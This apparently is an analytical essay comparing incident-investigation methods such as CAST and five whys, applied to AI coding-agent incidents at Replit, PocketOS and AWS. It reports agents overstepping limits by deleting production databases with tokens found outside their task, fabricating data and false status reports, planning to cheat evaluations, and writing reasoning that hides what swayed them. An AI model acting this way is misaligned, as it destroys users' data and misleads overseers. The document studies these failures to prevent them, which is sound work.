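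An earlier STPA would help with a later CAST. According to Henderson's summary of the handbook, the list of scenarios from an STPA should in theory include the accident. If it doesn't, the analysts missed something or the system changed after they finished. If it does, the company may have identified the scenario without putting an effective control in place. No such list is public for Replit, but finding "agent changes live data during development" on an old one would suggest that the company knew about the risk and didn't give it enough priority. Its absence would suggest that the analysts hadn't thought of it.

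The software around a model can create many hazards. The 2026 paper *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to a tool that uses language models to analyse hazards. It identifies hazards such as a model call that nobody logs and a report that the tool emails while validation errors remain. These hazards would exist whichever model the tool used, and so would the hazard from a scaffold that runs database commands without approval.

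Investigators will also need better records. *AUDITA* (2026) describes a system that would keep certified records of what groups of agents did, both for blame-free CAST analyses and for deciding who is liable and for how much. The two uses may conflict. Leveson warns that blame leads people to hide information, and a company that expects its records to appear in a lawsuit has a reason to record less.

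### What "made sense" can mean for a language model

Walsh and Schulker could explain the care-management algorithm by naming what engineers had trained it to predict. That explains much less about a language model in an agent, which has no comparably narrow task. Leveson's question of why a person's action made sense at the time also seems to assume a mind with beliefs and intentions.

Analysts can use CAST without settling whether a language model has beliefs, because Leveson applies the idea of a process model to software as well as people. Schiaparelli's computer, for example, had the wrong altitude. Engineers could find that altitude as a number in the computer, but they cannot find a similar entry in a language model that reliably records "this database is empty". *RL-STPA* (2026) makes the related point that analysts have to reinterpret the steps of STPA for controllers trained by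 trial and error, because the steps no longer correspond to engineered components.

An investigator can make the question workable by asking what information made this model likely to output this command. The prompt is the best available substitute for a process model, because it contains nearly everything specific to the project that the model could use at that step. The investigator needs the prompt as it was when the model issued the command.

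Leveson distinguishes information that is available from information that a person can observe, and the distinction also applies to agents. Replit had internal documentation, but Masad acknowledged that the agent could not access it. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that doesn't fix a bug because its scaffold shows it only some of the error messages. In both cases, calling the output a mistake by the model would miss the reason for it.

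For the Replit deletion, the logs could support several explanations of the agent's account that the database was empty and the push was safe:

| Finding in the logs | Where to look for the flaw |
|---|---|
| The records had gone before the push | An earlier command or fault |
| The records were there, but a tool reported an empty database | The tool, or the database it was connected to |
| The tool reported the records correctly, but the model's text called the database empty | The model's use of its input |
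| The freeze was missing from the prompt | The scaffold |
| The freeze and correct data were in the prompt, and the model still requested the push | How the model chooses actions, including its training |

More than one row could apply, and an outsider can't tell which ones do without the logs. Only the third and fifth point mainly to the model.

The prompt is still an incomplete substitute, because a model also brings general expectations from its training. Developers usually run `db:push` on test databases, so a model may treat the command as routine unless the prompt indicates that the data is live. This is a hypothesis about the Replit agent, which Replit could test by rerunning the step with a clear statement that the database holds live records. If the model then stopped requesting the push, the missing statement would be a good part of the explanation.

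The same kind of test can show that an explanation is false. Suppose Replit reran the step with a tool output that listed all the records. If the model requested the push just as often, the apparently empty database would not explain the command, even if the agent's account sounds sensible. The agent's written reasoning at the time could suggest what to test, though it may not reflect what actually led to the command. The agent's later statement that it panicked is even weaker evidence.

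Investigators already often have to infer a pilot's process model, or what the pilot believed, from recordings, charts and the view from the cockpit. They know how tired or hurried people behave, whereas a human-sounding explanation of a language model's behavior may be quite wrong. But Replit could replay the agent's decision with one input changed, which nobody can do with a pilot.

Leveson's premise of good intentions is harder to apply to AI agents. It is a sensible assumption about pilots and nurses, but an investigator should treat it as an open question for a trained model. Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI agent whose written reasoning contained a plan to cheat on an evaluation by skipping unit tests. The agent may have had accurate information about the tests. Better feedback would not have corrected the problem, because the flaw was in what the agent was trying to achieve.

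CAST can handle this if the investigator records the agent's apparent goal separately from its process model. Leveson already looks for conflicting goals in people, such as safety and speed. For the Replit agent, the investigator would ask whether it was trying to complete a task that conflicted with the freeze, and would test this by removing the task and rerunning the step. Nothing public indicates that the agent was working against Lemkin, but its fabricated data and reports are a reason to check whether it had put making the app appear to work ahead of following his rules.

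## Whether the analysis stops at "the model erred"

Supporters of CAST complain that people who look for a root cause tend to stop at the component nearest the loss. In an agent incident that component is usually the language model, because it produced the harmful command. "The model erred" may well be true, but someone who stops there hasn't asked who gave the model access to live data, or what information it had. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of 487 events, supports this complaint by describing agent failures as system failures, in which a model's behaviour combines with credentials, tools and delegated authority.

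The complaint is mostly about how investigators use the methods, since even five whys could trace the Replit incident to a default setting. The dispute therefore depends on what makes investigators stop and where they have stopped in real cases.

### Six reasons to stop

*The Case of the Misnamed Cities* (Barroso, 2026) discusses an incident in which Google Maps showed the wrong names for some American cities. Specialists had checked the data but missed the states with the errors. Barroso, a reliability engineer at Google, gives six reasons why an investigator might stop at those specialists: the cause is familiar, it explains the incident simply, somebody can do something about it, it is convenient and politically acceptable, the investigator can't trace events back through a human being, or the investigator runs out of information.

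Blaming the model is an especially familiar and simple explanation. Most people have heard of an AI "going rogue", and they can follow the story without knowing anything about databases. But the explanation can be false. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, checked 253 reports of agent incidents against more detailed sources and corrected 76 of them. In one case, a headline blamed an agent for deleting the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's investigation attributed the deletion to human error.

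Which causes can be fixed depends on who is investigating. Anthropic can retrain a model, while a customer can only switch to another one or rewrite the instructions. A customer looking for a fixable cause should therefore look past the model to permissions and passwords. A model cannot object to a finding, so blaming it is politically convenient for the customer who granted it access and the platform that ran the command, but much less so for a company that sells the agent.

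The model can look like the same dead end as a person, but investigators can run it again. Wang and colleagues rebuild reported incidents offline in two versions, which differ only in the hazard that the report blames. For a model M, they measure the effect of the hazard H on the harm h as

τ_M = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)].

This is the chance of harm with the hazard in place minus the chance with it removed. In the experimenters' version of the Replit incident, an agent has to fix a bug during a code freeze, and the project's tests use the production database. In the control version, the tests use a temporary database. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions with the production database and in none of the 15 control sessions.

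The experiment supports the shared database as a cause of this kind of loss. It can't show why the Replit agent acted as it did in July 2025, because its agents ran a test suite instead of `npm run db:push`, used newer models, and lacked Lemkin's long conversation. About half of the sessions with a shared database ended without harm, so the model's choice also made a difference, and the experiment gives no reason to leave the model out of the analysis.

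Missing information is a good reason to record a cause as unknown, but a poor one for naming the model.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. Its founder, Jer Crane, described in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* how an agent deleted the company's production database on 24 April 2026. The agent ran in Cursor, a code editor, and used Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment when it encountered a credential mismatch.

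The agent then searched for an API token, which is a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane's company had created the token to add and remove web domains at Railway, the company that hosted its data, but the token also allowed far more destructive operations. The agent used it to send Railway one request to delete the storage volume that held the live database. The database and the backups that Crane could see were gone in nine seconds.

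The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Crane wrote the post before knowing whether Railway could recover the rest. Leib (2026) reports in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that Crane announced the recovery on Sunday, and that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive, Jake Cooper, connecting with Crane. Mahmoud Abdelwahab states in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the customer has all its data back.

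Other reports are less reliable. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* mentions a remaining gap of three months, which probably comes from Crane's first post. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent found a key for Amazon's cloud. An investigator who started from Smith's account would examine the wrong company's permissions.

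### What PocketOS and Railway blamed

Crane and Railway broadly agree on the sequence of events. They differ on what was wrong with Railway's product.

| Cause | Crane | Railway |
|---|---|---|
| The agent tried to fix a small problem by deleting a volume | Cursor advertised safeguards, but its rules were only text in a prompt | A "rogue customer AI", in Cooper's words |
| The token allowed too much | Railway offered no narrower kind and gave no warning | Narrower kinds existed, but the right choice wasn't obvious |
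| Railway deleted the volume at once | The API asked for no confirmation | An old endpoint lacked the 48-hour delay that the dashboard had |
| The backups disappeared | Railway kept them in the same volume | They only looked unavailable, and Railway also had copies elsewhere |
| The model | Left for a later post | Agents work from an interpretation of a task, which can drift |

Neither party's analysis stopped at the model's error. Both accounts also cover permissions, deletion rules and backups, even though nobody here seems to have used CAST. This counts against a strong version of the critics' complaint. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) does stop at the model, and its machine-written explanation attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision". The entry is meant to establish whether an event counts as an AI incident,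 so there is less reason for it to cover other causes.

Crane and Railway each examined the other's failings more thoroughly than their own, and the analysis tends to stop at the boundary between the two businesses. Crane writes that PocketOS would never have stored the token if anyone there had known what it could do, but doesn't ask why an agent working on staging could read the file. Railway admits that its design steered people towards tokens with too much access, but Cooper's phrase still places the AI on the customer's side.

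Both are partly right about the token. Abdelwahab lists tokens that cover a whole account, a workspace or a single project, and a project token can be limited to one environment. A token limited to staging would have prevented this loss. But PocketOS needed the token to manage domains, presumably including those of its live service, and Abdelwahab does not list a simple token limited to managing domains. A token for the production environment might still have let the agent delete the volume.

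The accounts also don't explain a delay at Railway that had nothing to do with the model. Crane alerted Cooper within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. The recovery then took half an hour. An investigator using CAST would ask who at Railway knew about the extra copies and why nobody told Crane sooner. The delay may have mattered as much to the rental companies as the deletion did, because an answer on Friday evening would have spared them most of Saturday's trouble.

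### The Kiro disruption: stopping at the user

An analysis can also stop too early at the user. In December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track spending, failed in one region. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442*, engineers had reportedly let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, and it deleted and recreated part of the environment, causing an interruption of about 13 hours. This account comes from the Financial Times, which relied on people familiar with the matter.

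Amazon published a reply blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The company called the event extremely limited, said it had received no customer inquiries about it, and argued that a misconfigured role could cause the same problem with any developer tool or a manual change. PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* also reports a spokesperson's statement that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that users configure what it may do.

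Amazon is probably right that the role was a cause, but that doesn't support "not AI", because an event can have two necessary causes. If Kiro did delete the environment, the counterfactual test has to cover both its access and its choice to delete, since a human engineer with the same role might have chosen a smaller repair. Outsiders can't apply the test because Amazon's reply doesn't describe what Kiro did.

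Stopping at "user error" also leaves open why somebody had such a broad role and why nobody checked the change. Amazon seems to have asked at least one of these questions, since its new safeguards include mandatory peer review for production access, which changes the organisation rather than correcting one user. A senior AWS employee quoted by The Decoder called such outages "small but entirely foreseeable", since engineers had let an agent resolve a problem without intervention. The same employee described a second outage, but Amazon denies that it affected AWS.

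Barroso's last reason fits this case well. Amazon sells Kiro, so a finding about a user's settings harms it less than a finding about the agent. Railway sells hosting, so blaming the agent would harm it less than blaming its hosting. These incentives don't make either company wrong, but readers should be most careful with the part of an explanation that suits its author.

### What an agent's confession is worth

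After the Replit deletion, the agent's output stated that it had "panicked". When Crane asked the Cursor agent why it had deleted the volume, it produced a longer confession that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane treated this as a statement on the record and used it as evidence that the safety rules had failed.

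When a user asks a model why it did something, the model generates text that fits the conversation so far. By then the conversation includes the deletion and an unhappy customer, so an admission of guilt fits well. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) describes a similar effect in people. In experiments from 1977, Nisbett and Wilson asked healthy people why they preferred one item to another, and they gave sincere reasons that had not guided their choice. The paper suggests that language models may likewise produce plausible explanations unconnected to the processes they describe.

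*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) gives some direct evidence. Six leading models had to work out which text a teenager had written. At the end of each of 603 sessions, the researchers revealed the answer and asked the model to explain its reasoning. One model was especially self-critical, using a word such as "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations. It described the bias more fluently than the other models did, yet its judgements were the most governed by that bias. Guessing ages is very different from running database commands, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model's thoughtful self-criticism is a correct diagnosis.

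Crane's agent also confessed to more than the quoted rule supports. The rule forbids destructive commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code, unless the user asks for them. Deleting a Railway volume is not a git command. The agent argued afterwards that deleting a volume is worse, which is a reasonable extension of the rule, but it is unknown whether the model had applied the rule that way before it acted.

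An agent may even admit to ignoring a rule that was not in its prompt when it acted. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 28 of them, the scaffold had dropped the user's instruction when it shortened a long conversation. If the user then quotes the rule in an angry message, the rule is back in the prompt, and the model could easily apologize for disobeying it.

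Agents often do not admit their errors. In 68% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had happened. It apologised in 21% and gave a false account of events in 11%. Right after erasing a file, one agent reported that no problems had occurred.

Reasoning that a model writes before it acts is better evidence than an explanation it writes after a deletion, because only the earlier reasoning can influence the action. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tested this influence in simple grid worlds. When the researchers moved the beginning of the reasoning from one decision into another, the model's action followed the transplanted text.

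But a model's earlier reasoning can leave out what influenced its decision. Researchers test this by adding a misleading hint to a question and looking for cases where the model adopts the hinted answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that reasoning models acknowledged relying on such hints less than 20% of the time. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), 12 open-weight models answered 498 questions with six kinds of hints. The model's private reasoning diverged from the answer it showed the user in 55.4% of the 10,506 cases where a hint swayed the answer. The rate ranged from 19.6% to 94.7% depending on the model, so an investigator can't assume that every agent's reasoning is equally reliable.

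At PocketOS, a confusing error message could have made deletion look like a normal repair, even if the agent's reasoning never mentioned the message. The agent's confession is still useful as a list of things to check. Logs would show whether the agent opened Railway's documentation and which rules were in its prompt. Cursor could also test the agent's claim that it guessed by rerunning the step with a message stating that the volume holds production data.

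### The case for stopping at the model

There is a good argument for making the model the main finding. Railway's new delay protects only Railway's customers, and separate databases protect only Replit's. If Anthropic trains a model to check what a volume contains before deleting it, everyone who uses the model benefits, including people who don't know about token permissions. Some passwords will always be stored badly, and this training would also help when an agent finds one.

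Wang and colleagues give this argument some support. Of the 72 incidents they studied that caused harm in the real world, 62 involved no attacker. In those, the agents missed an ordinary hazard while doing what their tasks required. Across the rebuilt incidents, agents using five current models still made the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard present. The same weakness therefore appears in products from several developers, long after the first reports. Crane was already paying for the most capable model available, so only a developer could have supplied a better one.

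The file-misuse reports show the limits of this argument. Zhong and colleagues count the model as a cause in 168 of the 290 reports and the scaffold, which they call the harness, in 218. At least 96 reports must therefore involve both (168 + 218 − 290 = 96), so "the model erred" would be wrong in 122 reports and incomplete in at least 96. These proportions may not hold for agent incidents in general, because about 70% of the reports came from GitHub, where people often file complaints about a particular tool, and 83 described a weakness that had not yet caused harm. But a better model would not fix the cases in which the instruction had already disappeared from the prompt.

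A dangerous arrangement can also exist without any error by the model. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) describes three developers who had turned off approval for each command because it slowed their agents down. Two of the agents deleted tables on production systems. The developers had made these tables for temporary use and meant to rebuild them, so nobody lost anything and the company did not treat the deletions as security incidents. An investigator looking for a model's mistake would find none, although the same access could have destroyed a customer's records.

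The second argument for naming the model is that when an analysis lists a dozen causes in four companies, the model's developer can deflect responsibility by pointing to the other eleven. *AUDITA* notes that courts, insurers and regulators need to know who was responsible. A blame-free analysis isn't designed to establish this.

The PocketOS incident shows how this could happen. Crane set aside the question of the model and asked readers to see the event as a failure of Cursor, Railway and the backups. Railway treated drifting interpretations as something agents do. Both published analyses went beyond the model, but neither raised questions for Anthropic, which trained it. When The Deep Dive covered the recovery, neither Anthropic nor Cursor had made a public statement.

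### The reply from CAST: training and release are controls

A CAST investigator can accept that Anthropic should be held accountable and still refuse to stop the analysis at "the model erred". People at Anthropic decided what to train the model to do, which tests to run before release, whether the results were good enough, and what to tell companies that build agents with it. In STAMP, these decisions are all control actions. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) explicitly includes failures that come from governance, organisational structure, and interactions between people and AI systems.

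For PocketOS, the investigator would add Anthropic to the control structure above the model and ask questions such as these:

- Had anyone tested Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks in which it could find a password that it had no reason to use?
- Who saw the results, and could they have delayed the release?
- Did reports of earlier deletions, including Replit's, reach the people who designed the training?
- What had Anthropic told Cursor about the model's reliability with destructive commands?

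The answers would be more useful to the developer than a label. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* found that some failures come from missing information and others from how the model acts on the information it has. Better tool messages may fix the first kind, but the second needs a change to the model or something that blocks the command. If an investigator reruns the step with accurate data and a clear rule in the prompt, and the deletion still happens, that is good evidence for "the model erred". The next question is why the developer's tests missed the error or, if they caught it, why the developer released the model anyway.

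Such tests are becoming cheap. Wang and colleagues built their incidents so that a developer can rerun them on each new model for $0.54 to $47. They published in November 2026, so nobody can fault Anthropic for not using them before April. If a developer skips comparable tests from now on, an investigator can examine that decision. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) points out that a developer that already had an STPA could reuse its control structure to start a CAST quickly.

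Giving each controller its own entry in the analysis addresses much of the worry about diluted responsibility, because Railway's responsibility for its token doesn't remove Anthropic's duty to test. It doesn't establish how much responsibility each party bears, which a court or an insurer needs to know. It also works only if the model's developer is in the diagram, and the CAST analysis of the Replit deletion had to leave Anthropic out.

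*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) raises a broader doubt about whether STAMP applies to systems that engineers specify through examples rather than written procedures. It also warns that an analysis is valid only within the scope set for it, and that a detailed analysis can make people overconfident. Investigators who leave out the developer for lack of evidence need to say so next to their findings, or readers may conclude that the model's training played no part.

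## What each method would have had Replit change

Most of the recommendations from the four Replit analyses come from more than one method. The table lists each recommendation once, with every method that leads to it.

| Method | Recommendation | Who must act | Future incident it would prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five whys (access chain), root cause analysis, Swiss cheese, CAST | Separate the development and production databases by default, and deny the agent write access to live data | Replit | Development work, by an agent or a person, changes live records |
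| Root cause analysis, Swiss cheese, CAST | Hold database commands until the user approves them | Replit | A harmful change that the user would recognise and refuse |
| Root cause analysis, Swiss cheese, CAST | Have the scaffold enforce freezes | Replit | Any change to code or data during a freeze |
| Five whys (instruction chain), root cause analysis | Choose or train a model that follows standing rules more reliably | Lemkin, Replit, Anthropic | Unrequested changes while the rule is in the prompt |
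| Swiss cheese, CAST | Let users find and restore backups without the agent's help | Replit | A temporary loss becomes permanent |
| CAST | Show users which data is live and what has happened to it, with information taken from the database itself | Replit | A user exposes real records unknowingly, or discovers damage late |
| CAST | Name an owner for recovery information | Replit | A user gets false advice after a loss |
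| CAST | Check product claims against the agent's permissions | Replit's management | Customers trust the product with data it cannot yet protect |
| CAST | Send reports of broken freezes and invented data to someone who can restrict the agent | Replit | Small failures continue until a large one |

The main change the methods share is separating the databases. Five whys leads to this change only if the team follows the access chain, while the other methods cover both chains. Ries's version of five whys, which calls for a fix at every level, would also lead to the approval step.

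Some of the differences between the recommendations come from the choice of remedy and have little to do with the method. A team that finds the model ignored the code freeze could recommend firmer wording, a more obedient model or a scaffold that enforces the freeze. Only the scaffold would still work if the freeze instruction had dropped out of the prompt.

CAST is missing from the row about the model because the CAST analysis left out Anthropic for lack of evidence. The simplest method therefore produced a recommendation about the model that CAST, the most thorough method, did not.

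### Whether root cause analysis would have found the rest

Four recommendations come only from CAST. The counterfactual test helps to show which of them a careful root cause analysis would also have reached.

If Replit had put a notice on Lemkin's project warning that the agent could change the records in his live app, he would probably have asked for a second database, so the missing notice passes the test. Even five whys identifies the missing notice, since one answer in the access chain is that Lemkin didn't know the databases were shared.

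The same recommendation also covers feedback after the damage, which the test excludes. Lemkin learned of the deletion from a failed batch job. An earlier alert after the deletion could not have prevented it, but would have shortened the time he relied on false reports. A root cause analysis would cover such feedback only if the team opened a second investigation into why he found out so late.

Recovery information has the same problem, since the false claim about rollback also came after the deletion. A team that investigated the claim separately would probably recommend the fix Masad promised, which according to LatestLY would force the agent to search Replit's documentation.

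CAST adds the question of who has to keep that information correct. Two of Replit's own pages seem to disagree about what a rollback restores. *Checkpoints and rollbacks* stated in mid-2026 that a rollback leaves the database unchanged unless the user selects an extra option. *Data recovery* lists the development database among what a rollback restores and mentions no such option. Replit may have changed the feature between the two versions, but an agent that searches both pages could still give a customer either answer. A named owner would have a reason to notice the discrepancy.

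Product claims are harder to connect to the loss. TechTarget reported that Replit's website billed the service as "the safest place for vibe coding". In March 2025, Replit's *Secure vibe coding made simple* invited customers to "build with confidence" on "production-grade" databases. At the time, an agent working on an unfinished app could write to live data. Lemkin might have kept real records out of the app if Replit had described its product more cautiously, but nothing public shows that he relied on these claims. A strict root cause analysis would leave them out as unproven. A CAST investigator would include them, because CAST requires asking where Lemkin's beliefs came from, but couldn't prove that they mattered either. It would still be worth having someone compare each claim with a list of the agent's permissions before Replit publishes it, because this takes little effort.

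The early warnings easily pass the counterfactual test, because the records would probably have survived if someone at Replit had seen that the agent was overwriting parts of the app on day four and had restricted it. An Accimap can include such warnings, but CAST makes looking for them a standard step.

So a careful root cause analysis could have covered the notice about live data and the handling of early warnings. It would have had to start from a different event to cover feedback after the damage or an owner for recovery information, and it would have needed more evidence to cover the product claims.

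### If the agent had made a different mistake

A remedy that works only against `npm run db:push` would be of little use, because the next agent may do something else. Three variations on the incident test this:

- **Another command.** While building the app, the agent deletes the records with a direct database query.
- **A published change.** The agent removes a table from the app's design, and the removal takes effect on live data when Lemkin publishes the app.
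- **A faulty feature.** The agent writes a feature that overwrites records once customers use it. The agent itself never touches the live database.

| Recommendation | Another command | A published change | A faulty feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate databases | Prevents the loss | Delays it until publication | Does not prevent it |
| Approval of database commands | Prevents it if Lemkin understands the query and refuses | Prevents it if publishing also needs informed approval | Does not prevent it |
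| Enforced freeze | Prevents it during a freeze | Prevents it during a freeze | Prevents it only if the feature is not yet live |
| More obedient model | Prevents it if a rule covers the query | Prevents it if a rule covers the design | Probably does not, since a bug need not break a rule |
| Backups that work without the agent | Limit the loss | Limit the loss | Limit the loss if somebody notices in time |
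| Feedback about live data | May lead Lemkin to separate the data first | Helps him judge the change | Helps him notice the damage |

Separate databases don't protect against a mistake that the user then publishes, and people build apps to publish them. Requiring approval also protects less if people see so many requests that they stop reading them or turn them off.

Backups and feedback help with all three mistakes because they depend much less on how the damage happens. The faulty feature is the hardest case for backups, since it may damage a few records a day for weeks before anyone complains. By then, a seven-day history would no longer include intact versions of the records damaged first. Restoring the whole database would also erase valid changes customers made since the backup.

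The other three recommendations apply before or after the serious mistake. Accurate recovery information helps after any loss. More cautious product claims might keep real records out of an unfinished app, and then none of the mistakes would matter much. Acting on early warnings helps only if smaller mistakes come before the serious one, as they did in Lemkin's trial.

### Separate databases: a fix Replit had already announced

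Replit had identified the main remedy before the deletion. In a post about safer vibe coding, it announced that it was introducing separate development and production databases. It also announced that it was sandboxing the agent, with operating system restrictions meant to prevent it from accidentally erasing important files. Soto linked to the post on 21 May 2025, about eight weeks before Lemkin lost his records.

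Replit's engineers would therefore have learned nothing new from an analysis that ended with "separate the databases." Thom explains in *Building Production-ready Apps with Automated Database Migrations on Replit* that the original design used a single database because it made changes simpler. It would have been more useful to find out why customers still had to separate their databases by hand in July, a question Replit has not publicly answered. CAST leads analysts to that question by having them ask who could have delayed a feature or scheduled the fix earlier.

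Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported on 24 July, soon after the deletion, that the separation was in beta. Replit offered it for new apps first, and heise reported that it should reach all users and apps within a few weeks without users having to do anything.

During the transition, a user reported in the forum thread *Development Database?* that Replit had labelled an existing app's only database "Development Database", although real customers were using its data. Someone replied that the label had changed ahead of the migration. The new label briefly made it harder for that user to tell which data was live, which is the problem that the CAST recommendation on feedback is meant to solve.

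By late 2026 the protection was much stronger. According to Replit's *Development and production*, the agent cannot modify the production database. For most apps it can view live data, but only through a read-only copy. Changes to the database's structure reach the live version when the user publishes the app. Thom explains that Replit prepares these changes with a deterministic tool, so they do not depend on a language model's output.

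Replit then flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test the app on a temporary copy of production, and applies the changes only after the user approves. NDTV lists staging environments among Replit's plans, and the temporary copy does much of what Masad wanted from them. This process covers the approval step for published changes, but the user has to understand what Replit is asking. For example, if someone renames a column and doesn't confirm the rename when asked, Replit drops the data in it.

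There are still ways to end up with one database:

- New apps get a production database automatically when the user first publishes them, provided the development database contains data. Apps with an older kind of development database get one only if the user turns on a setting.
- Users can undo the separation. In *No longer a way to keep PROD and DEV databases in sync*, someone who found two databases annoying asked how to go back, and another user suggested pointing the live app at the development database.
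- Under Replit's older system, copying an app also copied its database connection, so two apps and their published versions could share one database. Replit shut these shared databases down on 8 June 2026.

A later complaint shows why the exceptions matter. In *Agent deleted data from a paying customer!*, a user reported that the agent had twice deleted a customer's database by repeating an earlier deletion, after the user had told it never to do so again. One reply suggested the user might be running the live app on the development database. Nobody confirmed this, and the thread gives only the user's side. If that was the case, the deletion happened for much the same reason as Lemkin's, even though Replit had already introduced the fix.

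### Rollback: more options, but a different button

Replit has expanded its recovery options. By default, users can now restore the production database to any second in the previous seven days, according to Replit's recovery guide. They can shorten this period to six hours or turn the feature off, and some paid plans allow 28 days. On 4 September 2026, Replit added daily backups of production databases, which users have to switch on, according to Releasebot's *Replit Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

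The rollback button no longer restores the production database, which is what Lemkin needed. Masad had described a one-click restore of the entire project, but a customer who lost live records and used the button now would get back only the code and perhaps the test data. To recover the records, they would have to find the separate restore function in the database settings.

This design is sensible because rolling back live data along with the code would erase any orders customers placed in the meantime. But it makes correct recovery information more important than it was in 2025. On 6 November 2026 Replit announced that the agent could check documentation, current outages and known issues when a user asks about contacting support. That helps if the documentation is right. A recovery notice in the database tool would be safer, since the user could read it without asking the agent.

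### Planning mode and the missing freeze

Replit released plan mode on 5 September 2025 in response to complaints about the code freeze. *Replit puts AI coding agents on a leash with plan mode* (Sawers, 2025) explains that in this mode the agent could inspect the project, search documentation and answer questions, but could not change code. Anthropic had added a similar mode to its coding tool, Claude Code, in June 2025, so an investigator who knew other agents could have suggested this safeguard straight after the deletion.

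Plan mode would probably have stopped the database push if it had existed and Lemkin had switched it on for the freeze. Replit's *Plan mode* describes it as a way to ask questions without changing the project's "code or data". It would also have stopped most other direct changes by the agent, whatever mistake led to them. But it only works if somebody turns it on. The default was build mode, in which the agent could make changes, and Lemkin had been rewriting pages with the agent that same day.

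Lemkin welcomed the idea, but SaaStr concluded that plan mode "wouldn't seem to truly enforce code freezes". That criticism is fair, because a freeze should apply to everyone working on a project until someone with authority lifts it, but plan mode restricts the agent only for users who select it.

The safeguard seems to have weakened in late 2026. An earlier version of Replit's guidance, *Plan vs. Build Mode*, described a switch that made the agent's access to code read-only. The later *Plan vs build mode* tells users to ask for a plan in plain language, "without a separate mode", and to say explicitly if they don't want Replit to carry it out. Replit's *Build with Agent* also advises users to ask Replit to wait for their approval. The page on plan mode still describes the switch, so it is unclear which users have it. For users without it, pausing the agent once again depends on a typed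 instruction and how a language model responds to it.

Separate databases make this less dangerous than it was for Lemkin, because an agent that ignores the instruction can damage only code and development data. A user who has pointed the live app at the development database has neither protection.

In November 2026, Replit introduced Missions, in which several agents work towards a larger goal. The user agrees a budget and "approval boundaries" with Replit before work begins. These boundaries could enforce a freeze if the scaffold blocks any action outside them, but if they are only text in a prompt, they have the same weakness as Lemkin's rules. Replit does not say in its announcement which they are.

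### What Replit has not clearly fixed

Users can now find out which database their live app uses. Replit's guide suggests asking the agent, but also explains how to check without it, by looking for a recent order in the production database or comparing the connection settings. These independent checks are useful, but a user has to suspect a problem before making them. The guide also warns that `REPLIT_ENVIRONMENT=production` can appear in the development workspace and does not mean the workspace is connected to live data. A person or an agent could easily misread this variable.

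In September 2026 Replit added more than 65 kinds of event, including agent activity, to its audit logs, but only on its Enterprise plan. Nothing public shows whether Replit has made someone responsible for recovery information, checks its marketing against the agent's permissions, or sends customers' complaints to someone who can restrict an agent. These are internal arrangements, and the missing post-mortem would have been the natural place to describe them.

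On 23 October 2026, Replit also released a Monitoring Agent that can investigate problems in a live app, then attempt and test a fix. With an experimental setting called Auto-republish, it publishes the fix without waiting for the user. Replit also applies database changes and asks for approval during publishing, so it should check whether an automatic fix can include a database change and, if it can, who approves it.

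## What happened when the same incident was analysed by two methods

Several researchers and engineers have compared two or more methods on the same incident. Their cases include a mapping error, two nuclear industry events, a train derailment and a ferry disaster. As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published such a comparison for an AI agent incident. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls incident analysis "nascent" in AI safety. The work it lists, such as using language models to suggest causes for fault trees, proposes methods but does not compare them.

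### Google's misnamed cities

Google Maps users in the United States began to see labels such as "Indianapolis city (balance)" instead of "Indianapolis". The Census uses "balance" to mean the part of a merged city and county that excludes its separately governed towns. Barroso traces the labels to a Census dataset of city names covering all 50 states. The dataset passed Google's evaluation, Google published it, and users reported the odd names. Staff corrected some names by hand before engineers rolled back the whole dataset.

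The original analysis found two root causes. The evaluation tool could not detect incorrect city names, and the policy for importing data did not specify how to choose which states to check. Specialists had apparently checked four states that had no problems, while the misnamed cities were in six others.

Seven actions followed. Four concerned the tool:

- detect naming problems automatically
- flag characters such as brackets and colons
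- block the publication of large datasets with naming problems
- write instructions for switching on particular checks

The other three were to check prominent cities such as Indianapolis and Nashville, send large changes in names for manual review, and form a team to review the most important datasets.

In the CAST analysis, Barroso asked why the import team had not changed its policy. The team believed the existing policy would catch any problem in the Census data. Earlier datasets had been evenly distributed, so a few states could represent the rest, and the team had never imported Census data with city information.

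A short calculation shows why that belief mattered. If an error affects every state, checking any four will reveal it. If it affects six of the 50, and somebody picks four states at random, the chance of missing all six is

(44 × 43 × 42 × 41) / (50 × 49 × 48 × 47) ≈ 0.59.

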